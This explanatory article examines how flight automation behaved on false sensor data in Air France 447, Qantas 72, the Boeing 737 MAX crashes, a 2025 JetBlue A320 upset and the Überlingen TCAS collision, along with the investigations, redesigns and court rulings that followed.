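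On flight 447 the change began with the airspeed measurements. Three Pitot probes, small heated tubes that face the airflow, measure its pressure, and separate computers use these measurements to calculate three speeds. The flight control computers normally use the middle value. If one speed strays too far from the others, they discard it and average the remaining two. If those two disagree, the computers discard them as well and change to alternate 2. They also change to alternate 2 if the value in use falls by more than 30 knots in one second. Giving up the protections when the data are doubtful is sensible, because protections acting on false data pushed the nose down on Qantas flight 72 and on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. But the pilot then takes over just when the crew's own speed displays may be wrong.

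A red message and a sound like a cavalry charge alert the crew that the autopilot has disconnected. Further messages appear on a central screen with room for seven lines, and some limit markings disappear from the speed scale. The screen does not direct the crew to the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which Air France listed among those that pilots had to recognise the need for and start themselves.

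### From disconnection to impact

The captain had left the cockpit to rest eight minutes before the failure. The copilot in the right seat, who was flying, had 807 hours on that aircraft type, and the copilot in the left seat had 4,479.

At 02:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected, and automatic control of engine thrust disconnected within seconds. The speed shown on the left display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The aircraft rolled to the right, and the pilot flying responded by moving the stick from side to side, almost to its stops. He also pulled it back, raising the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds. According to a simulation in the BEA report, the aircraft would have rolled gradually without his inputs but changed little in pitch or height.

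Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot said "we've lost the speeds" and mentioned alternate law. These were the two important facts, but neither man connected them with the procedure. The copilot read out messages in no clear order, saw that the aircraft was climbing and asked the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose a little, but the aircraft kept climbing. At about 02:10:36 the left airspeed display became valid again after 29 seconds of false readings, and showed 223 knots. By 02:10:49 the roll was under control, the nose was about 6 degrees up and the angle of attack was still just under 5 degrees.

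At 02:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled back again. About 15 seconds later all three displayed speeds agreed, at 185 knots. In alternate law the computers no longer limited the pilot's nose-up commands, but they still adjusted the horizontal tail automatically to help carry them out. Within a minute they had moved it from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed.

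The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet. At 02:11:37 the left-seat copilot took the controls, but his colleague took them back almost immediately. Neither announced the change. The captain returned five seconds later, when the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. Nobody diagnosed the stall, and the recordings ended at 02:14:28.

The continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The interval was that short because the climb, not the sensor failure, slowed the aircraft. If the crew had held the pitch and thrust roughly steady, they would have had much longer to understand the failure. On another flight, the crew kept control through three minutes and 20 seconds of false readings.

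### Why the stall warning misled

The stall warning sounds when the angle of attack exceeds a threshold, which depends on the measured speed and is lower at high speed. With all three probes iced up, the computers worked from an abnormally low speed, and the threshold rose to about 10 degrees. That probably explains why the warning sounded only in two bursts of less than a second soon after the autopilot disconnected. With correct speeds, it should have lasted longer and then sounded a third time, but the crew heard only fragments that could easily have seemed false.

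The second problem came after the aircraft had stalled. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the system treats the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the stall warning stops. The designers wanted to avoid spurious warnings when the airflow was too weak to position the sensors properly. On flight 447 the air was meeting the probes at such a steep angle that they gave very low readings, although the aircraft was falling fast. The warning stopped at about the moment the captain entered the cockpit. About 35 seconds later the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, but as the angle decreased the speeds became valid and the warning started again.

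A pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall, although the pattern was not consistent. The warning restarted ten times in the last few minutes, and BEA links two of those restarts to nose-up inputs. The pattern also cannot explain how the stall began, because the warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds while the pilot kept pulling back. It better explains why the crew did not recover. The captain had missed the start of the emergency and might have judged it more independently than the copilots, but he arrived as the clearest evidence of a stall disappeared.

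It is harder to say why the crew did not act on those 54 seconds of stall warning. BEA cites research in which people under heavy workload failed to respond to rare or unreliable alarms, especially when the alarms conflicted with what they saw. Many crews in similar events had thought the stall warning inconsistent with the situation. A 2004 Airbus bulletin had mentioned an "undue stall warning" as a possible symptom of incorrect speed or altitude data.

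### Crew handling, procedures and training

The BEA's summary of causes lists six events. The first is the disagreement between the measured speeds, and the other five concern what the crew did or failed to do. According to *The Final Chapter*, in the trade magazine Flying, the report is mostly about training and expectations. That reading is compatible with the list, which describes the crew's errors but does not itself explain them.

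BEA examined 13 earlier flights with usable data in which an A330 or the closely related A340 lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected each time, and the investigators found no sign that any crew had applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Four crews did not identify the problem correctly. Yet all 13 aircraft stayed within the flight envelope, and apart from deliberate descents their height varied by only about 1,000 feet. Missing the procedure was therefore not enough to cause an accident. Flight 447 differed in that a pilot kept pulling back on the stick, although 13 flights are a small sample for comparison.

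A fourteenth case was more like the accident. When an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM lost reliable speed readings in 2003, both pilots made the same first mistake as the Air France crew by pulling the nose up, and the angle of attack reached 10 degrees. But they pushed the nose down hard each time the stall warning sounded, and the aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its original height.

The procedure was simple once a crew had chosen it. The pilots were to switch off the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the flight director, a pair of crossbars that shows the pilot which way to steer. They then set a pitch and thrust from memory, which in cruise meant raising the nose to 5 degrees, and looked up more exact values once the aircraft was stable. This is the kind of drilled response that Bainbridge thought could gain time. But Air France had divided the procedure in two, so crews had to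 judge the danger before they could choose the right instructions. The memory actions applied only if the false speeds dangerously affected the flight. Otherwise the crew went to a written checklist, which had no reminder to switch off the automatic systems. Some crews in similar events did not use the procedure because they took its title to mean doubtful speeds, and they had no doubt that theirs were wrong.

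All three pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. That exercise was set at low altitude, and the three airspeed readings drifted together, so no alarm sounded. Air France pilots said it involved little or no surprise. On flight 447 the failure came at night, in turbulence, with a burst of alarms. All three pilots had earlier qualified on the smaller A320, and that training covered the approach to a stall, also at low altitude. The later A330 course and the regular refresher training did not cover it again. Simulators could not reproduce a fully developed stall, because their makers had no flight data for one.

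Airbus's training manual stated that the protections made training in recovery from unusual attitudes unnecessary. That is true only while the protections are working, and pilots are most likely to need the training when they have just lost them. This is probably the most serious training weakness that the investigation documented.

### Displays and probe certification

The displays may have reinforced the error. The flight director's crossbars disappeared when the speeds disagreed and came back whenever two speeds matched. Nobody had switched the system off, so the reappearing bars directed the pilot to hold a climb, at 6,000 feet a minute for ten seconds and later at 1,400 feet a minute for most of the first minute of the stall warning. It is uncertain whether he was following them. The cockpit did not directly show him the angle of attack, which the stall warning depended on.

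The probes met the certification rules in force. Those rules covered icing from supercooled water, up to 30,000 feet and down to −40°C, but not the ice crystals likely to have blocked the probes at 35,000 feet. From 1995, Airbus added its own ice crystal tests, though no wind tunnel could reproduce every condition found in flight. Between February 2005 and March 2009, airlines reported to Airbus 16 incidents in cruise that were probably due to blocked probes, nine of them in 2008. After two such incidents, Air Caraïbes decided to replace the probes on all its A330s with a newer model. The European regulator reviewed the incidents with Airbus and concluded on 30 March 2009, two months before the accident, that it did not need to make the change compulsory.

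Airbus had classed the loss of reliable airspeed readings as "major", below "critical" and "catastrophic", because it assumed that crews trained in the procedure would cope. Requiring airlines to replace the probes might have prevented the accident, but tests could not show how well the newer probe would perform in the worst conditions, so the safety case still depended on pilots managing without reliable speeds. In earlier recorded incidents, crews had mostly managed by holding the aircraft steady, without using the procedure that was meant to justify the classification. The regulator could have treated that as evidence that the training was not working, even though no aircraft had yet crashed.

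### What changed, and the French courts

BEA made 41 recommendations on matters including training, simulators, cockpit design and certification. When it reported in 2012, an international working group was studying how to train pilots for loss of control, with exercises designed to surprise them and, in some cases, flights in aerobatic aircraft. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that the crash led to new rules for airspeed sensors and changes in pilot training, and that Airbus replaced the type of probe involved only after the crash. Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* says that the crash brought no major technical changes. The two accounts are compatible if new probes do not count as a major technical change.

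The central question in the criminal case was also why the crew had failed. A Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter in 2023, finding that both had made mistakes but that nobody had proved these caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal overturned the acquittal and fined each company the maximum of €225,000. According to AP, the case against Air France was that it had not trained crews for iced probes despite knowing the risk. Prosecutors accused Airbus of doing too little to warn airlines urgently or to make sure crews received training.

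Air France and Airbus blamed the pilots. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, as saying that the first court had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots acted. The appeal court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". That finding goes too far as a description of what happened in the cockpit, because the pilot's inputs put a controllable aircraft into a stall. It is easier to defend as a judgement about who could have prevented the accident, because the companies had years of incident reports and the crew had less than a minute before the stall warning.

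Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that there could be another full trial if that court found fault with the ruling.

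## Qantas 72 and the Boeing 737 MAX: protections act on false data

The computers on Air France 447 turned off stall protection because the airspeed readings disagreed. Eight months earlier, on 7 October 2008, another A330 had kept its protections, but they acted on a false reading. Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its computers twice pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a different function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false data, and the crashes killed 346 people. On the Qantas and 737 MAX flights, the automation responded to the false data as its designers had specified.

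### How false data passed the A330's filter

Three sensors on an A330 measure the angle of attack, and each sends its reading through a separate air data unit. As with airspeed, the computers usually take the median, or middle value, so that a single bad reading doesn't distort the result. If the readings are 2°, 2° and 50°, the median is 2°.

ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport accident investigator, explains why Airbus used a more complicated method for angle of attack. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand sensors may be wrong by a similar amount, and they would outvote the left-hand one even if it was the most accurate. Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, one from each side, and kept sensor 3 for checking.

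One bad value can distort an average, so Airbus added safeguards. The computers compared the three readings 25 times a second. If one stayed too far from the median for more than a second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. If the reading from sensor 1 or 2 deviated even briefly, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds instead of the current readings. They also limited how fast the value could change.

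The weakness lay at the end of the 1.2 seconds. For a single sample, the computers accepted the average of whatever sensors 1 and 2 then showed, without checking it against the median or limiting the change. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation with this sequence:

1. The true angle was 2.3° when the reading from unit 1 jumped. The computers held 2.3°.
2. The jump lasted less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
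3. A second jump, to 50.6°, was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out. The computers averaged it with sensor 2's correct 2.3° and got about 26°.
4. The second jump lasted about another 0.4 seconds. When it ended, the limit on rapid changes, which was meant to keep false values out, made the computers return from 26° only gradually.

A second jump that began and ended within the 1.2 seconds would have had no effect, and one that began later would have started a new holding period. The filter stopped almost all of the many spikes unit 1 sent that day. The unit probably produced them by attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another. The ATSB found most possible triggers unlikely but could not determine whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had disturbed a chip.

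Airbus introduced the flaw in 1991–92, when it redesigned this part of the software to fix a problem found in flight tests. The company's safety assessment had listed the dangerous outcome, a false high reading that pushes the nose down, but nobody identified this flaw as a possible cause.

### What the aircraft did and what the pilots could do

The false 26° reading triggered two functions at once. Stall protection commanded 4° of nose-down elevator, and a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed added 6°. The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon. The captain pulled his sidestick back immediately, but the input had no effect until the reading fell below the triggering threshold, about 1.8 seconds after the nose-down command began. The aircraft lost about 150 feet before it responded to him, and 690 feet in all.

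At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the cabin ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve of them had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment. A second, weaker pitch-down came less than three minutes after the first, and this time the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed there 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

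The pilots could not resist the false command while it lasted. They could have prevented it only by switching off the air data part of unit 1 during the two minutes between its failure and the first pitch-down. The ATSB concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected them to do this. No message or light identified the unit's air data as faulty. The crew were dealing with false stall and overspeed warnings and a stream of caution messages, none of which suggested that the flight controls were at risk.

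Limits built into the two functions kept the accident from being worse. Below 500 feet, stall protection acts only after two seconds of high readings, and the computers would reject the unit before a spike could last that long. The other function does not work at low speed or with the flaps down. If the false value had exceeded 30°, the computers would have switched to alternate law and turned off stall protection, so the aircraft would have pitched down less.

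The ATSB therefore classed the failure as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic". European guidance allowed hazardous failures at a rate of up to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, or one in ten million hours. The A330 and the similar A340 had flown more than 28 million hours with this one case, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is within the limit, but a rate estimated from a single event is uncertain. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the true rate could have been twice what the guidance allowed.

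### MCAS: one sensor and repeated commands

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tends to raise the nose at high angles of attack. Boeing added MCAS, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, to make the aircraft handle as certification rules required. When the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the pilot was flying by hand, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The A330's protection moved the elevators for a couple of seconds, whereas a change in the position of the tail, known as trim, stays until the pilot or a computer reverses it.

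MCAS took its angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two sensors, so it could not check a bad reading against the other. When a false reading made MCAS push the nose down, pilots naturally responded by adjusting the tail with an electric switch on the control column. Releasing that switch reset MCAS, and if the reading was still high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) is the Indonesian investigator's final report on the first MAX accident, the Lion Air crash off West Java on 29 October 2018. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing had followed US guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. Boeing had also not examined the effect of repeated false activations.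 KNKT concluded that Boeing's assumptions about the crew were wrong and that, given this and the repeated activations, the failure did not fit the "major" hazard class Boeing had assigned it.

That class matters because certification guidance allows lower reliability when the expected harm is smaller. Airbus had put the loss of reliable airspeed in the same class. In both cases, an optimistic view of the pilots helped to justify weaker engineering. Boeing's estimate also covered only the first few seconds of a recurring problem.

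Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that KNKT listed nine contributing factors, so the single sensor does not fully explain the crash. KNKT also criticised the airline's maintenance. The Independent quotes KNKT's finding that the aircraft manuals and pilot training did not mention MCAS, which made it hard for the crew to diagnose the problem and choose the right procedure. The pilots could have stopped MCAS with two cockpit cut-out switches that disconnect electric power from the tail's trim motor, but they had to recognise a fault in a system that nobody had told them about.

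### The cut-out switches on Ethiopian 302

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, had more information. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigator, Boeing had told all MAX operators about MCAS four months earlier. Regulators had ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions for countering it, but Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that the regulators had not required formal training.

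When MCAS acted on a false reading, the pilots partly reversed its movement of the tail with the electric switches and pulled on the control columns. After the second activation they used the cut-out switches, as Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* describes. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric switches they had been using to correct the trim, leaving only a hand-turned wheel.

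The cut-out switches stop the tail from moving further but do not return it to where it was. The tail was still pushing the nose down, and both pilots were pulling on their columns to resist it. In AVweb's account, *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance*, the captain asked whether the trim was working and the first officer said it was not. The hand wheel did not help because the aircraft was flying so fast, according to The Independent. The pilots then restored electric power to try the switches again. This also restored MCAS, which pushed the nose down once more. The aircraft hit the ground about six minutes after take-off.

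In practice, the pilots had to correct the trim electrically and then cut power to the trim motor before the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. Nothing in the cockpit showed them how much time they had left to do this, although on paper they had full authority over MCAS throughout the flight.

Investigators disagreed about how much of this was the crew's fault. In the Ethiopian final report, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the statement of cause begins with repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, according to the text reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures that existed at the time. It also thought the sensor's vane had broken off after hitting something, most likely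 a bird. BEA (2023), which had taken part in the investigation, agreed with EAIB about MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance, especially between the loss of the vane and the first MCAS activation.

The NTSB may well be right that a crew could have recovered, but that does not make the original design acceptable, because safety depended on almost every crew carrying out the steps in the right order and in time. The BEA's request is also reasonable, since the crew's handling before MCAS acted affected the aircraft's speed and how much time they had later.

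### The redesign of MCAS

The US and European regulators reviewed Boeing's changes before letting the MAX fly passengers again. The FAA published its summary on 18 November 2020, and EASA published its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* on 27 January 2021. Three of the changes directly address the way MCAS failed.

Boeing first made the flight control computers compare both angle-of-attack sensors. If the readings differ by more than a set amount, the computers switch off MCAS and the related speed trim system for the rest of the flight and tell the crew, according to Sassofia (2020). This addresses the single false reading that started the trouble on both flights. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* adds that the computers compare the readings after processing them, so the check also catches processing errors.

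A disagreement between two sensors shows that one is wrong, but not which one. The A330 has three, so it can reject the odd one out and keep using the others, whereas the MAX has to turn the function off. This is acceptable because, as Leeham News explains, pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS or speed trim.

The next change limits MCAS to one activation each time the sensors register a high angle of attack. The system cannot act again until the angle has returned to a low value. Releasing the trim switch no longer resets it, so pilots who correct a false activation do not have to do so again five seconds later.

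Finally, Boeing limited how far MCAS can move the tail. Boeing's *737 Updates* states that MCAS will never command more than the pilot can counter with the control column alone. This addresses what happened on flight 302, where the tail had moved so far that the pilots depended on the cut-out switches and then on a wheel they could not turn. The limit also helps when both sensors agree on the same wrong value, which the comparison cannot detect. MCAS might then activate falsely, but only once, and the pilot could counter it with the column.

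With these limits, the three-second assumption matters much less. If a pilot takes ten seconds to react to a false activation, the tail will have moved only once, and the pilot can still counter that movement with the control column.

### The A320 pitch-down of October 2025

False data can also arise inside the computer that moves the controls, and comparing sensors may not catch them. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. The aircraft lost about 100 feet in smooth air, according to the NTSB's preliminary report of 29 January 2026, summarised in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. Eighteen passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries, and the flight diverted to Tampa.

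BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* gives early data from the US authorities. The pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot, which stayed on throughout, corrected it. It probably occurred while control was switching between two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). JetBlue's defect report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, identified ELAC 2 as the cause, and the airline replaced it. Unlike on Qantas 72, where the stall protection overruled the captain, other automation corrected the error in this incident.

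At the end of November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data in one type of ELAC running a software version called L104. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command, according to AirInsight. European and US regulators issued emergency orders, and about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. On most of them, airlines installed an update or went back to an earlier version of the software, according to SIDC, a space weather centre in Belgium. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed modification within days.

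The solar explanation is disputed. Visual Approach, an aviation newsletter, found no intense solar radiation on 30 October, whereas a strong solar event on 11–13 November caused no known problems. Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computers. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that their lawyers point to the switch between computers rather than solar radiation.

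Neither objection rules out a particle strike. As the ATSB noted in the Qantas case, high-energy particles are always present at cruising altitude, so one could disturb a chip even when solar activity is low. A strike could also have caused the fault that made the computers switch. This shows only that a strike was possible, and the NTSB's findings are still preliminary. The software action was sensible whatever the cause, because it was quick and the suspected fault could move the elevator.

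### Better checks, weaker automation or easier override

After Qantas 72, Airbus relied mainly on better data checks. It removed the 1.2-second holding period and added a test that rejects a unit's air data for the rest of the flight if its angle of attack keeps jumping. It also reviewed how the computers process other measurements from the same units. Better checks leave the protection at full strength for a real stall, which is a strong argument for them on an aircraft like the A330. But designers can only test for errors they have imagined. The A330's original filter was also a safeguard, and its flaw went unnoticed for 16 years of service.

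Extra sensors help only if they fail independently. Airbus knew that if two A330 sensors drifted together, they would outvote the correct one, but it considered this too unlikely to guard against. Comparing readings cannot remove that risk entirely.

Weaker automation still limits the harm when the checks miss an error. The MAX redesign limits how far and how many times MCAS can move the stabiliser, and the A330's restrictions near the ground had a similar effect. But weaker automation may also do too little when the danger is real. That drawback was small for MCAS, which the aircraft could fly without, but it would be larger for the A330's stall protection. The Air France crew were able to stall their aircraft because that protection had been lost.

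An easier override would have done little for the passengers of Qantas 72. If the sidestick could have overruled the protection at once, the captain might have recovered sooner and lost less height, but the aircraft's first movement threw people upwards before anyone could react. A sudden pull on the sidestick could have made things worse, since the ATSB warned that overcorrecting would have increased the forces in the cabin. An easy override would also let a mistaken pilot defeat a protection that was working correctly.

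Overriding the automation is more useful when the false data persist and the crew know what to switch off. The same air data unit on the same Qantas aircraft had failed in the same way in September 2006, without affecting the flight path. That crew switched off its air data after 30 minutes, when they noticed a fault light flickering. In October 2008 there was no such light, and the crew left the unit on. Airbus then told pilots exactly which existing switches to use, and when another Qantas A330 had the fault on 27 December, its crew switched off the air data in 28 seconds.

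Pilots will usually be too late to override a strong command that lasts a second or two, so designers have to rely on better checks and a limit on the command's strength. A clear procedure can be enough when a fault continues for minutes, provided the automation has not already moved the controls further than the pilots can correct.

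## Collision avoidance in the air: when crews must obey the machine

Unlike the protections on the A330 and the 737 MAX, which moved the controls, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) only instructs pilots to climb or descend. Yet pilots must follow that instruction almost without exception, even when an air traffic controller has ordered the opposite. German investigators called for a worldwide rule to that effect after two aircraft collided over Überlingen, near Lake Constance, in July 2002, killing all 71 people on board. The rule cannot help near the ground, where TCAS stops issuing these instructions. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided at Washington, too low for TCAS to issue them, and 67 people died.

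### From interrogation to instruction

Controllers normally keep aircraft apart, and TCAS is a backup for when they fail. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigator's final report on the Überlingen collision, describes how it works. TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, and they reply automatically. It uses the reply time to calculate each aircraft's distance, finds its direction with a directional antenna, and gets its altitude from the reply. TCAS needs no ground equipment, but it cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off.

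Every second, the computer estimates how long each aircraft will take to reach its closest point. In the simplest case, this is the distance divided by the closing speed. For aircraft that converge slowly, TCAS also applies a minimum distance, according to FAA slides, and it gives no instruction if the two aircraft will pass far enough apart horizontally.

Above 20,000 feet, a traffic advisory comes 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. A voice calls "traffic, traffic" and the crew look for the other aircraft, but must not manoeuvre yet. If the two would still pass too close vertically, a resolution advisory to climb or descend follows at 35 seconds. At lower altitudes the warning times are shorter, down to 20 seconds for a traffic advisory and 15 for a resolution advisory.

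When both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". The pilot should switch off the autopilot, begin climbing or descending within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. If that is not enough, an "increase" advisory calls for 2,500 feet a minute.

Doing the opposite of a resolution advisory is much more dangerous than ignoring it. Suppose two airliners are level at 36,000 feet and closing at 720 knots, or 0.2 nautical miles a second. The traffic advisory comes when they are 9.6 nautical miles apart, and the resolution advisory at 7. Each pilot takes five seconds to react and about three more to reach a climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute, which is 25 feet a second. By the closest point, one aircraft has climbed and the other has descended about 700 feet each, so they pass about 1,400 feet apart.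 If one crew ignores its advisory and stays level, they still pass about 700 feet apart. But if that crew moves in the same direction as the other aircraft, at the same rate, the vertical gap is zero.

### The controller at Zurich

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying north towards Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on tracks that crossed at right angles. They were over Germany, in airspace managed by the Zurich control centre.

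One controller was handling all of Zurich's traffic because his colleague had gone to rest, an unofficial practice that management had tolerated for years. When a delayed Airbus approached Friedrichshafen airport, he had to guide it from a second workstation, on a different radio frequency.

His equipment was also in a degraded mode, because technicians were reorganising the airspace sectors that night. The radar screen no longer displayed conflict alerts. Nothing on it indicated this, and he did not know. The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were off and the backup system had a fault, so he spent time trying unsuccessfully to call Friedrichshafen. An audible conflict alert still worked and went off 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it.

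Controllers in Karlsruhe received a conflict alert on their own system about two minutes before the collision. They tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, where the responsible controller had not yet noticed the danger. The rules did not let them instruct the aircraft without first coordinating with him, and they could not reach him.

The BFU calculated that the controller needed to order the Tupolev down by 21:33:49 to keep the required 1,000 feet between the aircraft. He gave the order exactly one minute after that, 43 seconds before the collision. TCAS was about to issue its own instructions, but in 2002 there was no working link to show them to the controller.

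### Two crews and two sets of instructions

Investigators recovered the TCAS memory from the Tupolev's wreckage, which also held data received from the Boeing. Combined with the cockpit and radar recordings, it gives this sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Nautical miles apart | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 9.9 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | 8.5 | Controller begins his order to descend | |
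| 21:34:56 | 7.1 | Advisory to climb, as the pilot starts to descend | Advisory to descend, which the captain follows |
| 21:35:03 | 5.7 | Controller repeats his order | |
| 21:35:10 | 4.3 | | Advisory to increase the descent |
| 21:35:19 | 2.5 | | Crew report a "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | 1.5 | Advisory to increase the climb | |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

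In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor, whom the BFU regards as the pilot in command, replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The controller's second call ended the discussion, but it placed the other aircraft to the right of the Tupolev when it was on the left. The copilot spoke up again when TCAS issued the command "increase climb", but the crew kept descending.

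The crew had some reason to trust the controller, who had a radar picture and had mentioned crossing traffic. But the picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision. By then he was busy with the Airbus again. The BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if he had not already told them to descend. That seems likely, since they were starting to descend when the advisory sounded.

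The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls because his copilot had gone to the lavatory. He switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and reached the required rate of descent within 12 seconds of the advisory. He responded correctly, but the controller had given him no order, so his response does not show what he would have done in the Tupolev, where the crew had to choose between the controller and the machine.

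The Boeing pilots had practised advisories in a simulator, but the Tupolev's operator had no simulator with TCAS, and according to the company its pilots had never received a real advisory. Their manual prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to an advisory, but described looking out for other aircraft and obeying controllers as the most important means of avoiding a collision.

The international rules were no clearer. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, stated in a technical annex that pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory. But its operating procedures, which pilots were more likely to use, allowed them to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. Neither document covered a controller's order that contradicted TCAS.

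The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. According to the BFU, simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the original TCAS advisories would have separated the aircraft safely. The controller wanted the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed level. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet.

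### Why TCAS did not reverse its advisories

TCAS can reverse a pair of advisories if one crew goes the wrong way. At Überlingen, a reversal would have sent the Boeing up and changed the Tupolev's instruction to match what its crew were already doing. The version on both aircraft, 7.0, could do this only if four conditions held:

- At least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory.
- At least four seconds remained before the predicted collision.
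- The new directions would give a larger gap at the closest point than the old ones, and one of more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.

The designers wanted to prevent frequent reversals, which would have reduced crews' trust in the system. But the Tupolev and the Boeing descended at similar rates and stayed within about 100 feet of each other, so the system never issued a reversal. The "increase descent" advisory made matters worse, because the gap narrowed when the Boeing's captain obeyed it.

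Engineers had developed a change to this logic before the accident. Eurocontrol's analysis found that the change would have produced a reversal and enough separation, provided the Boeing's crew followed the new advisory. The article *TCAS II version 7.1* reports that monitoring in Europe found other cases in which version 7.0 failed to reverse while two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other. Version 7.1, which Europe now requires, has better reversal logic for these vertical chases, according to an FAA booklet.

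A reversal still depends on the crew who went the wrong way to keep going that way. The Tupolev's pilot began to pull back five seconds before the collision. If he had done that just after a reversal, he would have followed the Boeing upwards. Better logic can correct some mistakes, but the system works most reliably when both crews obey the first advisory.

### Priority over the controller, and the exceptions

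Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever a controller said before, during or after them. *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, on Code7700, a pilot's website, says that ICAO now agrees with this order of priority, which American pilots were already using. FAA guidance, as summarised in a presentation by the NTSB (2026), tells crews to respond immediately and manoeuvre as indicated, even if this conflicts with a controller's instructions.

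Under ICAO procedures already in force in 2002, once a pilot reports a manoeuvre ordered by the collision-avoidance system, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the clearance. This rule works only if the controller hears the first report. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report their manoeuvre, partly because the frequency was busy, and the controller missed the report because the Airbus was calling on the other frequency.

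Pilots keep some discretion, apart from their general legal power to break rules in an emergency. The BFU's proposed rule exempted crews when compliance would be too dangerous. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to a warning that the aircraft was about to hit the ground. FAA guidance from 2001 also let a crew disregard an advisory if they definitely had the other aircraft in sight and could keep clear of it. Later guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation adds that a crew who do not respond effectively take responsibility for safe separation. German guidance in force in 2002 said even a pilot who decides not to follow an advisory should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction, because the other aircraft may be relying on it.

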